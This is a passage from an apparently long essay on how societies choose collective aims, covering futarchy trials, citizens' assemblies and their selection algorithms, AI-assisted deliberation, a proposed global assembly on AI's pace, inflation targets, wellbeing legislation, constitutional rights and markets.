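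The forecasters and the committee each chose five projects, two of them the same. Deposits in the forecasters' choices grew by about $32.5 million more than deposits in the committee's, mainly because of one project that the committee had ranked sixth, one point short of its top five. The forecasters chose the two best performers, but also the worst. They predicted about $239 million of growth, but the actual figure was roughly $31 million. A committee member complained that the committee had been given little more than a list of names to choose from, though Optimism replied that it had been free to run its usual process.

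With so few projects, this is weak evidence that futarchy chose better. Optimism's *S7 Grants Council Impact Analysis* also found that the grants' apparent effect on deposits was no longer statistically significant after it adjusted for each project's earlier growth. Betting with real money might have made the forecasts more careful. The Uniswap Foundation used real-money bets to award a $100,000 grant in July 2025. The bets were settled on results a month later.

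Optimism's trial also showed how easily a definition can go wrong. Forecasters expected their favourite project, Rocket Pool, to add $59 million, but its official measure stayed at zero. People had apparently confused deposits of Rocket Pool's token across the network with deposits in Rocket Pool itself. A specialist organisation had this trouble with a single number over 84 days, so a country should expect more of it with an index of health, nature and income.

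MetaDAO's organisations avoid most of this difficulty because they have a token price. Their members bought the token hoping it would rise, so they largely agree on the aim, and anyone who stops agreeing can sell. The price is available every minute and reflects what traders expect in later years, so nobody has to design an index or wait a decade for it. But the price can settle only decisions big enough to move it. Blockworks' *Understanding futarchy on Solana* gives the example of changing a DAO's mascot, which traders would not expect to affect the price.

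Hanson's plan for testing futarchy starts with companies, which have a share price, and then moves to agencies such as central banks, where experts mostly agree on the goals of steady growth, low inflation and low unemployment. Whole nations come last. People agree less about the aim at each step, so early success would be good evidence that futarchy forecasts well but much weaker evidence that it can handle disputes over values.

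## Random samples of citizens who deliberate

Futarchy would leave the choice of aims to politicians. A citizens' assembly gives some of that choice to a random sample of the public, whose members study a question together before they answer it. The ancient Athenians filled most public offices by lot, and governments have recently revived the idea. The political theorist Hélène Landemore, one of its leading advocates, writes in *Fostering More Inclusive Democracy with AI* (2023) that the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, had counted close to 600 cases by 2020.

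An assembly usually works like this:

1. A government or other sponsor sets a question, and the organisers invite thousands of people at random.
2. Those willing to take part reply with details such as their age, sex and education.
3. The organisers draw the members from these volunteers in another lottery, which has to fill quotas, such as 19 to 21 women in an assembly of 40.
4. The members read briefings and question experts and campaigners.
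5. They discuss the question in small groups, with moderators who make sure that everyone gets to speak.
6. They vote on recommendations and publish a report.

Ovadya (2023) writes in *Reimagining Democracy for AI* that these groups usually have between 40 and 800 members, who often spend 40 hours or more on the question and get pay and childcare. The political scientist James Fishkin designed a shorter version called a deliberative poll. Its members answer the same survey before and after their discussions and don't write recommendations.

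Members have much more reason to study the question than voters do, because each member's vote is far more likely to decide the result. In an assembly of 99, if each of the others is equally likely to vote either way, one member's vote is decisive about 8% of the time.

### Who volunteers

Most people invited to join a citizens' assembly say no. Spada and Peixoto (2025), in *The Limits of Representativeness in Citizens’ Assemblies*, report that in the OECD's data, 4% of the people contacted by the median assembly said yes. Flanigan, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition*, studied recruitment for Climate Assembly UK, a national assembly that met in 2020. The organisers wrote to 30,000 households, reaching about 60,000 people, and 1,715 volunteered for 110 seats. Highly educated, older and urban people volunteered more often than others.

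The second lottery can correct for this. Suppose r people receive invitations for k seats, and person i accepts with probability qᵢ. If the organisers choose volunteer i with probability

k / (r × qᵢ),

then qᵢ cancels out, and everyone invited has the same overall chance of a seat, k / r. With 110 seats and 60,000 invitations, a volunteer from a group that accepts 1% of the time should have an 18% chance in the second lottery. One from a group that accepts 6% of the time should have a 3% chance.

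But organisers can correct only for differences they can see. People who hate meetings or distrust politics may refuse invitations regardless of their age and education, and their opinions may differ from those of people who accept. Some groups also produce too few volunteers for any correction to work. People who were not at all concerned about climate change should have had six or seven seats at Climate Assembly UK, but only four volunteered. This is the most damaging kind of bias for an assembly that chooses aims, because people's values partly determine whether they take part.

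Quotas also conflict with giving volunteers equal chances. If 80 of 100 volunteers are graduates, and half of a 20-member assembly must be non-graduates, each non-graduate has a 50% chance of a seat and each graduate has 12.5%. With a dozen overlapping quotas, nobody can work out fair chances by hand. *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies* (Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues, 2021) examined the lotteries for ten real assemblies. In one, 1,727 volunteers competed for 110 seats, so equal chances would have been 6.4% each. The software then in common use filled the quotas but gave some volunteers a chance of 0.03% or less. Flanigan and colleagues wrote a program called LEXIMIN that makes the lowest chance as high as the quotas allow, then the second-lowest, and so on. In that assembly, it raised the lowest chance to 2.6%.

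*Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition* (2024) explains that LEXIMIN is easy to manipulate because it ignores how high the highest chances of selection get. Someone who falsely claims a rare combination of traits can become almost certain of a seat. The method in *Maximally Random Sortition* (de Azevedo and Gölz, 2026) instead chooses at random among all assemblies that fill the quotas. It resists manipulation better and produces more varied combinations of traits, but it treats volunteers less equally. Across 47 real lotteries, the least likely volunteer's chance of selection averaged 3.4%, compared with 8.0% under LEXIMIN.

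Someone still has to decide which traits get quotas. An assembly on abortion could match the country's mix of ages and regions and still contain too few Catholics.

### Forty people are not a country

Even a perfect lottery can, by chance, select an assembly whose majority disagrees with the public's. Spada and Peixoto found that the median assembly had 40 members. If 60% of the public supports a policy, a random sample of 40 contains a majority for it about 87% of the time, compared with about 98% for a sample of 99.

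Members also influence one another, so a persuasive speaker could lead one assembly to a conclusion that another would reject. Spada and Peixoto therefore suggest running several assemblies on the same question and combining the results. This would also be a good test of the method, because if similar assemblies often disagreed, no single assembly should decide.

Many handbooks instead recommend that an assembly adopt only proposals that about 80% of its members support. This makes a proposal very unlikely to pass by luck. But it doesn't help if the volunteers are unrepresentative of the public, and it can block changes that most people want. If 60% of the public supports a change and nobody changes their mind, a randomly chosen assembly of 40 will reach 80% support less than 1% of the time.

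### Advice, referendums and legislatures chosen by lot

Most assemblies only advise. In France, the 150 members of the Citizens' Convention on Climate made 149 proposals in 2020. President Emmanuel Macron had promised to pass them on "without filter", but he immediately rejected three, and his government later weakened many others. The convention's task was to find fair ways to cut emissions by at least 40% from 1990 levels by 2030. Climate Assembly UK discussed how to reach net zero by 2050, already a legal target. Politicians had chosen the main aim in both cases, though the members still had to judge who should bear the costs.

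Other assemblies help prepare a referendum. Voters make the decision, but the assembly can affect which options they see and give them reasons to choose one.

The philosopher Alexander Guerrero would go much further and replace elected legislatures. In a 2014 article, he proposed about twenty single-issue legislatures on subjects such as health or agriculture, each with 300 members chosen by lot for three-year terms. He argues that voters know too little to control their representatives, which leaves powerful interests in charge. A lottery has no campaigns to pay for, so those interests couldn't choose the lawmakers, though they could still try to bribe or mislead them. In *Open Democracy* (2020), Landemore also defends lawmaking by people chosen by lot, but she prefers a body that can consider any subject, together with referendums.

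Only legislatures like these would settle values on their own authority. Guerrero's would do so one subject at a time. His health legislature could weigh cancer treatment against mental health care, but some other body would have to decide how much health matters compared with nature, a judgment that a national index requires. A general assembly like Landemore's could make that judgment. It could even set the weights of an index by having each member state ideal weights and combining them under the phantom-ballot rules.

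### Ireland's two results

In 2016 Ireland's parliament created an assembly of 99 citizens, chaired by a judge, and asked it to consider the constitution's near-total ban on abortion, which voters had added in 1983. The members spent five weekends on the subject. In April 2017, 87% of those voting opposed keeping the ban unchanged, and 64% wanted abortion to be legal for any reason, mostly with a time limit. A parliamentary committee then made similar proposals, and in May 2018 the public voted by 66.4% to 33.6% to remove the ban. If recommendations had required 80% support, the assembly would have recommended changing the constitution but not allowing abortion on request.

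This was clearly a dispute about values, and the assembly's conclusions were close to what the country later chose. But Flanigan and colleagues overstate the assembly's effect when they write that it led to the legalisation of abortion. Activists had campaigned for decades, and opinion polls taken before the assembly finished showed that most people wanted some change. The assembly's main effect was probably on politicians, who learned that a fairly ordinary group of people would support more change than they themselves had dared to propose. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* argues for studying lasting publics, such as the movements behind that campaign, more than temporary assemblies.

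In 2021, another Irish assembly, on gender equality, recommended amending the constitution to protect families not based on marriage and to replace a passage about women's "life within the home" with a duty on the state to support care. In March 2024, 67.7% of voters rejected the family amendment and 73.9% rejected the care amendment. Spada and Peixoto quote a report in which a government source said that faith in assemblies had been eroded.

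That reaction was partly unfair to the assembly, because voters were judging the government's wording. The assembly wanted to oblige the state to take "reasonable measures" to support care in the home and the wider community. The government's text committed the state only to "strive" to support care within families, and some disability campaigners opposed it as too weak. The phrase "durable relationships" in the family amendment also confused people. Still, nobody knows whether the assembly's own wording would have passed. The two cases suggest that an assembly can help a country make a change people are ready for, but can't secure their consent to a text somebody else wrote.

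### America in One Room

The Irish assemblies had no control group, so we can't tell how much the discussions changed people's minds. Fishkin's deliberative poll America in One Room had one. In September 2019, the research organisation NORC brought 523 registered voters to Texas to spend a long weekend discussing immigration, health care, the economy, the environment and foreign policy. *How Polarized is America . . . Really?*, by Dennis, Fishkin and colleagues, describes a control group of 844 people who answered the same questions but stayed at home.

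Stanford News reports that Democrats and Republicans started far apart on 26 of the 49 proposals. After the weekend they were closer on 22 of the 26, and on 19 the change was statistically significant. Some changes were very large. Republican support for making undocumented immigrants return home before applying to enter legally fell from 79% to 40%, and Democratic support for giving newborn children government bonds fell from 62% to 21%. The control group changed little, so the news that month can't explain the results. But people who agree to spend a weekend discussing politics may be more willing than others to change their minds.

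The changes in opinion don't seem to have lasted. PolicyEd (2022), an educational website, says participants moderated their views in the short run, and asks students why people "ultimately went back to their old views". But participation had a longer effect. *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, by Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues, found significant differences in how the two groups intended to vote about a year later, and attributes them to greater civic engagement.

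Fading effects are a problem for anyone who wants assemblies to choose long-term aims. People may have forgotten what they learned and gone back to hearing mainly from their own side, in which case their views at the end of the weekend were probably closer to what they would want on reflection. Or they may have felt pressure to be agreeable during the weekend and returned to their real opinions at home. It is hard to tell from a survey which explanation is right.

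### Did their values change?

America in One Room asked mainly about policies, so it doesn't separate beliefs from values, and neither do most of the chatbot experiments. A Democrat who stopped supporting the bonds may have cared just as much about poor children but learned what the bonds would cost or heard of a better way to help.

The political scientist Simon Niemeyer studied a jury of 12 Australian citizens who spent four days considering the future of a disputed road through the Queensland rainforest. Many of them changed their minds about the road. Niemeyer concluded that they had mostly become better at applying environmental values they already held, rather than acquiring new ones, once slogans about the road influenced them less. Twelve people are too few to settle whether deliberation changes values, but the result fits the evidence that opinions about policy usually change because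 of information.

Discussion may also make votes on aims easier to combine. Christian List, Robert Luskin, Fishkin and Iain McLean studied several deliberative polls and found in 2013 that people's rankings became closer to single-peaked, which makes majority cycles less likely. Participants seem to have agreed more about which issue divided them, though they didn't generally agree more about how to rank the options.

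### AI as a mediator

Moderators are expensive, and few people can talk usefully at once, so researchers have tried giving part of the work to AI. The best-known early attempt was the "Habermas Machine", which Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind described in *Science* in October 2024. They named it after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who wrote about the conditions for fair public debate. It worked in four steps:

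1. Each member of a small group in Britain wrote an opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model drafted several statements that the whole group might accept.
3. Another model predicted how each member would rank the drafts, and a voting rule combined the predictions to pick one.
4. The members criticised the statement, and the first model revised it.

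More than 5,000 people took part in the experiments. They preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and groups were less divided at the end. One experiment used a balanced sample of 200 people, like an online assembly. But the human mediators weren't professionals, and the participants never spoke to one another. A statement that everyone can accept may also leave out what they disagree about. "Growth matters, but so does nature" would win wide support without settling how much weight each should get.

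Later projects have mostly used AI to support human discussion. Also in 2024, Taiwan's government texted 200,000 random phone numbers to ask what to do about fraudulent online advertisements. It then selected 447 people, who met in groups of ten. Audrey Tang, the country's first digital minister, says that AI only facilitated, and that people had to convince the other nine at their table before an idea could go further. In Seoul, AI sorted and summarised comments from the wider public for an assembly of fifty residents on climate policy, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Supercooperation* (2026). The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that Fort Collins, Colorado, used AI to analyse more than 4,000 long responses about a disputed piece of land.

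Habermolt, a Singapore project, gives each user an AI agent that learns their views and argues for them in online debates. Users can read and correct what their agent said. This would let millions of people take part. But people in an assembly may change their minds because they have to listen to someone they disagree with, and a person who sends an agent doesn't have to do that.

### Deferring to strangers

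The philosopher Cristina Lafont accepts that assemblies can be useful but objects to giving them power. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. An assembly resembles the public when it first meets.
2. Its members then learn a great deal, and many change their minds.
3. The rest of the public hasn't done this, so the assembly's conclusions may no longer match what most people think.
4. If those conclusions become law, everyone else has to defer to people they didn't choose and can't remove.

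Fishkin replies that an assembly is meant to estimate what the public would think if everyone had the same time and information as its members, not to copy the opinions people already have. This is a good answer to the complaint that the assembly no longer resembles the public, but it doesn't explain why people should obey an opinion they don't yet hold.

The objection is stronger for values than for facts. Someone who hasn't studied carbon taxes has good reason to trust a hundred people who have, at least about whether such a tax works. She has less reason to defer to the assembly if it decides that nature matters less than she thinks. But she has some reason if members who began with her views changed them after hearing things she hasn't heard.

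A referendum meets the objection most directly, because it lets the public decide how far to trust the assembly. In British Columbia in 2005, 57.7% voted for a new electoral system that an assembly of ordinary citizens had recommended, just short of the 60% the government required. In Ontario two years later, 63% rejected another assembly's recommendation, so voters evidently don't defer blindly. Their trust depends partly on how representative the assembly is. In an experiment by Micha Germann, which Spada and Peixoto cite, even slightly unrepresentative assemblies seemed less legitimate to the public.

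Guerrero could reply that voters already have to obey politicians they didn't vote for. But voters can help remove those politicians, and Popper's case for elections rests on that power. Members of a legislature chosen by lot would leave on a fixed date whatever they did, so the prospect of removal wouldn't motivate them to govern well.

### Who chooses the question

Organisers can influence an assembly without bribing anyone, because they choose the question, the quotas, the experts and the moderators. If a government asks how to reach net zero, the question leaves out whether the country should have a different target. The French convention followed the Yellow Vests protests, and Spada and Peixoto report that some organisers now complain that governments use assemblies to manage protest instead of giving citizens power.

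Organisers usually answer by letting people from opposing sides approve the briefings and by publishing everything the members see. Members can also ask for other witnesses. These protections are sensible, but they take effect after someone has set the question.

Ostbelgien, the German-speaking region of Belgium, handles this better. Since 2019, a permanent council of citizens chosen by lot has decided which questions deserve an assembly, and separate assemblies have then discussed them. Ovadya points out that such bodies can check each other. Parliament has to respond to the recommendations but doesn't have to follow them, so an elected body still makes the final decision. If an assembly had the final say on national aims, control of its agenda would be far more valuable, and people would have far more reason to try to capture the council.

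### A global assembly on the pace of AI

In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (September 2026), Landemore and Tang propose a citizens' assembly for a decision that no single country can make. They note that the heads of several leading AI companies had just called for slower progress, but none could safely slow down alone. They compare this to a stag hunt. The hunters can catch a stag only if they all keep to their posts, and any of them can leave to catch a hare. Everyone prefers a share of the stag, so a hunter goes after the hare only if he doubts the others.

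Suppose a shared slowdown is worth 10 to each party, racing is worth 4, and slowing down while anyone else races is worth nothing. With one rival, slowing down has the higher expected value if the rival is more than 40% likely to do the same. With five rivals who decide independently, each must be more than 83% likely to slow down. Landemore and Tang therefore think the solution is assurance, not force. Independent evaluators inside the labs can help verify what companies do, but a rival government won't trust evaluators who work with the labs and judge them by the labs' own standards, so there must also be a witness that all sides believe.

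The assembly would reflect humanity's diversity and be independent of both the labs and national governments. In a 100-member assembly with seats in proportion to population, about 17 members would come from China and four from the United States, the two countries with the most power over the pace. Landemore had set out a fuller plan in August, in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*. It has three stages:

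1. AI companies use their chatbots to ask hundreds of millions of people what AI should and shouldn't do, and produce a draft "constitution" within months.
2. People from around the world discuss the draft online, with AI moderators.
3. Countries hold their own assemblies, and referendums where possible, and a global assembly then approves, amends or replaces the draft.

In the first stage, companies with a large interest in the answer would be in charge of collecting it, and they would reach only people who use their products. Landemore concedes that the result would have limited legitimacy and that AI models tend to compress the world's moral diversity. She relies on the later stages to correct this.

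Evaluators would have to find out whether a lab is secretly training a dangerous model, because a random sample of humanity has no special ability to tell. The assembly could decide how much risk of catastrophe is worth accepting for faster medical progress, a question of value that the labs now answer largely for themselves. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* (2026) proposes that assemblies also set limits in advance on what officials may do in an emergency, because there would be no time to consult anyone once the emergency began.

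In her August plan, Landemore names the United Nations as the natural convener of the global assembly, as she, Tang and Andrew Sorota had suggested in Fortune (2023). The constitution would have the same kind of force as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. No court can enforce the declaration, but governments face some consequences for ignoring it. Governments that refused to take part in the assembly might lose access to joint safety research or supplies of chips. That threat would work on most countries, but much less well on the United States and China, which would be better placed to cut off others.

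The proposal also depends on the race being a stag hunt. If a government thinks that winning the race is worth 12 and a shared slowdown only 10, it will race however much it trusts its rivals, and a witness won't change its mind. Even in a stag hunt, trust may be hard to create. Ovadya suggests that China might accept such assemblies if it controlled how the results were broadcast at home, but other governments would then wonder how freely the Chinese members could speak. The assembly would probably have the most influence on governments that already wanted to slow down and needed a reason to give their own voters.

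## Fixed goals, protected rights and aims left to individuals

Elections, national indexes and citizens' assemblies all let people keep choosing a society's aims. A society can also take some aims out of that process by fixing a goal in law, forbidding majorities to pursue certain aims, or leaving people to pursue their own.

### Inflation targets

Low inflation is probably the most successful fixed goal. Governments always have some reason to let prices rise. Suppose firms and workers expect 2% inflation and set wages to match. If the government pushes inflation to 5%, wages fall behind prices and firms hire more people, which helps the government before an election. But the next year everyone expects 5%, so employment returns to normal and the higher inflation remains. The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott showed in 1977 that even a well-meaning government can do better by binding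 itself in advance.

New Zealand was the first country to adopt a formal inflation target. Under a 1989 law, the finance minister and the governor of the Reserve Bank agreed on a public target, at first 0% to 2%, and the bank's experts then set interest rates independently to meet it. The law bound the government only loosely, since ministers could override the target by a public order and Parliament could amend the law by a simple majority. The euro area's goal is much harder to change. A treaty makes price stability the European Central Bank's main aim, and amending it takes the consent of every EU member state. But the treaty doesn't define price stability, so the bank's own officials chose a 2% target.

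Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers found in 1993 that rich countries with more independent central banks had experienced lower inflation since the 1950s, without noticeably worse growth or unemployment. Countries that particularly dislike inflation may be more willing to give their central banks independence, which would explain part of the pattern.

New Zealand's parties agree that the central bank should keep inflation low but disagree about what else it should aim for. A Labour-led government added a second goal, high employment, in 2018. The National and ACT parties promised to "remove the dual mandate" in their 2023 coalition agreement, quoted in Waatea News' *Beyond the Bottom Line*, and did so that December. Labour has since promised to restore it, according to interest.co.nz's *Labour promises return to dual RBNZ monetary policy mandate* (2026). It was still unclear after the November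 2026 election whether Labour could do so. *Final election results* (interest.co.nz, 2026) describes a deadlock in which the right needed the small Opportunity party to govern. The law has helped governments keep to the aim that both main parties share, but the employment goal has been added and removed as the party in power changed.

### Wellbeing goals in New Zealand and Wales

New Zealand has also tried fixing broader goals. In 2019 its Labour-led government produced a "Wellbeing Budget" that prioritised mental health, children and the environment, among other things. The *Public Finance (Wellbeing) Amendment Act 2020* then required every government to state the wellbeing objectives behind its Budget and explain how they would support long-term wellbeing. The objectives had to cover social, economic, environmental and cultural matters, but each government could choose its own. The Treasury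 chose the wellbeing indicators and had to report on them at least every four years.

Parliament repealed the requirement after six years, through the *Public Finance Amendment Act 2026*, a few months before the Treasury's second report was due. The finance minister, Nicola Willis, argued in the National Party's *Fiscal responsibility and disclosure beefed up* (2026) that a strong economy and better public services advance wellbeing anyway. Governments must still state long-term objectives for spending, revenue, the budget balance, debt and net worth.

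The government changed many other policies when it ended wellbeing budgets, which weakens the link the opinion piece in Waatea News draws between that decision and record homelessness. The Budget's report on child poverty is more telling. A 2018 law requires the report, but its length fell from 13 pages in 2023 to four in 2024, which shows that a government can meet a duty to report while reporting less.

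Wales has kept its goals for longer. Its Well-being of Future Generations Act of 2015 drew on a national conversation called "The Wales We Want", as The Good Lobby (2026) notes. The Future Generations Commissioner for Wales' *Cymru Can* (2026) explains that the Act has seven goals for 2050, and that new ministers have six months after an election to set objectives that contribute to them. In May 2026 the nationalist party Plaid Cymru replaced Labour, which had led every Welsh government since 1999. Plaid Cymru kept the Act but promised a review to make sure it delivers "meaningful, measurable change".

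The goals may have survived partly because they require so little. They include a prosperous Wales and a resilient one with healthy ecosystems, but the Act gives them no weights, so a minister can cite prosperity to build a road through a wetland or resilience to refuse it. They are therefore too indefinite to count as a societal objective. *Fit for the Future?* (2026), a report by the Welsh parliament's Equality and Social Justice Committee, found mixed results and reported complaints about the Act's "lack of teeth". It also found that the commissioner's funding arrangements made it hard for him to pay for formal reviews of public bodies, and it asked the next government to consider letting him start legal challenges against decisions that conflict with the goals. That would give the Act more force, but judges would then have to decide how much each goal counts.

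### Hanson's sacred goal

Robin Hanson wants a much longer-lasting goal, because he thinks modern societies are losing the ability to tell whether their values work. *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument* and *Considerations on Cultural Drift* set out his reasoning, which goes roughly like this:

1. People owe most of their progress to copying one another's behaviour. Cultures with useful habits grew and spread, while others shrank or disappeared.
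2. This works only if there are many different cultures and those with harmful habits suffer for them.
3. In the last few centuries most cultures have become more alike, and war and famine now destroy fewer of them.
4. Values still change, and so do the conditions people live in.
5. Values therefore change with little testing of whether societies that hold them survive, and they will tend to become harmful.

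Hanson's main example is falling birth rates. South Korean women now have fewer than one child each on average, and a country can't keep that up forever. But selection hasn't stopped, since groups with many children, such as the Amish, are growing quickly. Survival also doesn't make a culture good, since selection often rewarded cultures that conquered their neighbours. A society might reasonably accept a lower chance of surviving to treat people better.

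He also compares societies to companies in *Culture-Guiding Futarchy*, where he writes that firms stay in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, for less than 20 years, mostly because their cultures go bad. A reader replies that firms on the list have usually been lucky, and that luck doesn't last. Both explanations could be partly right, but we can't tell from the short stays alone which matters more.

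Hanson proposes that a large country adopt futarchy and base perhaps 30% of its official index on a sacred long-term goal, such as how soon a million people live in space. A collapsing civilisation couldn't achieve that, so traders would favour policies that prevented collapse. The rest of the index would cover ordinary aims such as peace, income and leisure.

Suppose a policy would cost two points on the ordinary aims and gain five on the space goal. The index would change by

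0.7 × (−2) + 0.3 × 5 = +0.1,

so the policy would pass. With a weight of 20% on space, the change would be −0.6 and it would fail. Somebody must also decide how many points to take off for each year's delay in reaching space, which matters as much as the weight.

Hanson suggests that test markets could show which goal and weight would best prevent collapse. But people would first have to agree that preventing collapse deserves large sacrifices, and no market can determine whether it does. In *Futarchy Futurism*, he imagines a government choosing goals that are already widely shared, and he reports polls on which goals people favour. That would make the goal another collective choice, though perhaps one that people made only once.

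Hanson expects later voters to keep the goal because people give up an ordinary aim when it becomes expensive but may "proudly suffer" for a sacred one. Religions have persuaded people to do so for centuries, but spaceflight has a weaker record. Through most of the 1960s, no more than half of Americans told pollsters that the Moon programme was worth its cost, and NASA's budget was already shrinking when astronauts landed there in 1969. If values drift as Hanson fears, people may also stop regarding space as sacred. A constitution could prevent later voters from changing the goal, but they could not then correct a bad choice.

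The remedy also seems to conflict with Hanson's own rule that markets may not approve policies that influence how a country defines welfare. Preventing cultural drift would require policies that change what people value, and those people would then elect the representatives who write the definition.

The goal could also distort policy. A reader of *Futarchy Futurism* objects that people value such goals only as means to something else. A million people living in space might indicate a thriving civilisation, but a government could also reach that number by sending people to live miserably in orbit.

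Hanson concedes that even the best experts have little idea how governments could change culture cheaply. He would start with companies, using markets to link measures of a firm's culture to its policies and share price. These markets would be a good test of whether traders can predict the effects of culture, but they wouldn't show whether a nation would keep a sacred goal for a century.

### Rights as limits on majorities

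Constitutional rights rule out some aims and some ways of pursuing others, without setting a society's aims. In *What does it mean for AI to be democratic?*, Masley imagines a town that is 80% Catholic and 10% Muslim. If residents vote on everything that gets built, the Muslims will probably never get a mosque. If the constitution protects religious freedom, the town can still limit noise and traffic, but it has to apply the same limits to mosques and churches. This protection doesn't require anyone to decide how much weight religion should have in a national index.

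Countries protect rights to different degrees. Amending the US constitution normally takes two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters of the states. Germany's constitution forbids any amendment that would abandon human dignity or democracy. Canadian legislatures can override many rights for five years, and can then renew the override.

Somebody has to decide what a right means, and in many countries judges have the last word. Jeremy Waldron, whose case for majority rule rests on respect for people's opinions, thinks this is a mistake where elected legislatures work reasonably well and most people take rights seriously. His argument has four main steps:

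1. People who care about rights still disagree about what they require, for instance on abortion or hate speech.
2. Constitutions state rights in general terms, so the text seldom settles these disagreements.
3. Judges disagree too, and they settle the matter by voting among themselves.
4. Giving them the last word therefore replaces a majority of elected representatives with a majority of a few judges, whom citizens didn't choose and can't remove.

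He adds that judges often argue about texts and precedents when they should be discussing the moral question. In his view, the British parliament's debates in the 1960s dealt with the morality of abortion more directly than the US Supreme Court did in 1973. Judges also don't always protect the weak. In 1905 the Supreme Court struck down, by five votes to four, a New York law that limited bakers' work to 60 hours a week.

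Waldron's argument is strong when both sides of a dispute take everyone's rights seriously. It is weaker for Masley's town, where most voters may simply want to keep another religion out. Waldron accepts that his argument may not apply where people are prejudiced against a minority. But someone then has to judge whether the majority is prejudiced or honestly disagrees, and the majority is badly placed to judge itself.

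Canada's system is a compromise in which a legislature can have the final say, but only by openly overriding a right. This gives rights limited protection. In 2019, Quebec used the override to ban many public employees, including teachers and police officers, from wearing religious symbols at work.

### Sen's liberal paradox

Amartya Sen's 1970 theorem shows that protecting private choices can mean rejecting something everyone prefers. His example involves two men, whom he later called Prude and Lewd, and one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a novel notorious for its sex scenes. Either Prude reads it, Lewd reads it or nobody does.

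- Prude would most like nobody to read it, but he would rather read it himself than let Lewd enjoy it.
- Lewd would most like Prude to read it, because he thinks it would do Prude good. His next choice is to read it himself, and he would least like nobody to read it.

If people may decide what they read, society must rank nobody reading the book above Prude reading it, because Prude would choose not to read it. Society must also rank Lewd reading it above nobody reading it, because Lewd would choose to read it. Together, these rankings put Lewd reading it above Prude reading it, but both men prefer the reverse. Whichever outcome society chooses, it either overrides one man's private choice or rejects an alternative that both men prefer.

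The two could agree that Prude will read the book and Lewd won't. But each would then want to break the agreement, and enforcing it would mean watching what they read at home. The philosopher Robert Nozick proposed putting rights first, so that people settle their private affairs and society ranks only the outcomes that remain. Lewd would then read the book and Prude wouldn't. Neither would get his first choice, which seems a small loss compared with having the state supervise their reading.

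The paradox also affects anyone who adds up people's preferences, as John Harsanyi proposed. They must decide whether to count the Catholics' wish that the Muslims had no mosque. If they count it, a large enough majority can outweigh a minority's freedom. If they leave it out, they are judging which preferences deserve to count as well as adding them up.

### Trade, association and exit

Friedrich Hayek thought a free society mostly doesn't need a common objective, because prices let people cooperate without ranking one another's aims. A farmer can sell wheat to a monastery and a casino without approving of either. If the harvest fails, the price rises, and each buyer decides whether to use less wheat or give up something else. Hayek argued in 1945 that prices combine knowledge scattered among millions of people that no central planner could collect.

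People can pursue shared aims through churches, unions, clubs and charities, and leave if they change their minds. The economist Charles Tiebout extended the idea to local government in 1956. If families can move easily among many towns, some can choose high taxes and good schools and others low taxes and fewer services, without having to persuade a national majority.

Leaving a country is much harder than leaving a club, because it can mean losing a job, a language and a family, and another country has to let the person in. Only about 4% of the world's people live outside the country where they were born. Children can hardly leave at all. In 1972 the US Supreme Court allowed Amish parents in Wisconsin to take their children out of school at about 14, although the state required attendance until 16. The decision protected the Amish way of life but may have made it harder for the children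 to choose a different one.

### How markets weigh what people want

Markets weigh people's aims against each other by what people are able and willing to pay. Suppose a clinic has one course of treatment to sell. Anna earns $200,000 a year and would give up 2% of it, or $4,000. Ben earns $20,000 and would give up 10%, or $2,000. If losing 1% of income hurts both of them equally, Ben wants the treatment five times as much, but Anna outbids him.

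Redistribution can fix this. If a tax moves $20,000 from Anna to Ben, she has $180,000 and will pay up to $3,600, while he has $40,000 and will pay up to $4,000. Ben then gets the treatment without any official having to compare their health.

Goldstein and Salib, in *Liberalism Forever* (2026), recommend taxes and transfers for this reason. They rely on a theorem that, under certain conditions, competitive markets can reach any efficient outcome if people start with the right amounts of wealth. An outcome is efficient if nobody can become better off without someone else becoming worse off. The theorem assumes transfers that don't affect behaviour, but real income taxes can discourage people from working. It also doesn't determine which efficient outcome to choose. Moving $10,000 would have left the treatment with Anna, so voters or officials still have to decide how equal incomes should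 be.

### What people have to decide together

Some choices can't be left to individuals because everyone has to live with the same result. A pacifist and her hawkish neighbour, for example, have the same army. If each paid for as much defence as they wanted, both would have reason to let the other pay, since the army would protect them both whoever paid for it.

Climate change has the same structure on a larger scale. If a ton of carbon dioxide does $190 of harm, spread over eight billion people, the average person's share is about two millionths of a cent. A driver who thinks only of herself won't spend even a dollar to avoid emitting that ton. Many people do more than self-interest requires, but probably not enough.

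Goldstein and Salib expect AI to make bargaining much cheaper, which would let polluters and the people they harm agree on an acceptable level of pollution. That could work well between a factory and a village, but the law must first say whether the factory may pollute or the villagers are entitled to clean air, because that determines who pays whom. People who will live in 2100 can't take part in the bargaining.

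Societies also have to decide who owns what, what counts as a crime, and how far to protect children from their parents and animals from their owners. Leaving religion, work and leisure mostly to individuals removes much of what people would otherwise fight over, but they still have to choose some of the most important aims together.

### Liberal institutions in the far future

Goldstein and Salib argue that markets and democracy will remain the best way to govern even if people settle other planets and AI transforms the economy. They think choosing good institutions matters more than describing an ideal future. They ask whether each of the standard arguments for markets and for democracy would still hold in that future.

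They think the jury-theorem argument for voting may weaken, because better technology could make individual forecasts so accurate that pooling votes adds little. But the argument from correcting mistakes gets stronger, because the future will be harder to predict and a dictator who lived for centuries could do far more damage than today's dictators.

They also consider a small group with good values that wants to seize power and build an excellent society. Suppose the coup has a 20% chance of succeeding and would then achieve half of all possible value, an average of 10%, while liberal institutions would certainly achieve 45%. These figures are hypothetical, and the same calculation would favour the coup if liberal institutions could achieve only 5%. The better argument against the coup is that people who seize power are often wrong about how good their values are, and nobody can then remove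 them.

Goldstein and Salib don't think their case depends on moral progress, because markets can satisfy people's preferences even if they are selfish. They acknowledge that this is less reassuring if a good life depends on something other than getting what one wants. Satisfying preferences through markets also does little for beings with no money or votes, such as animals.

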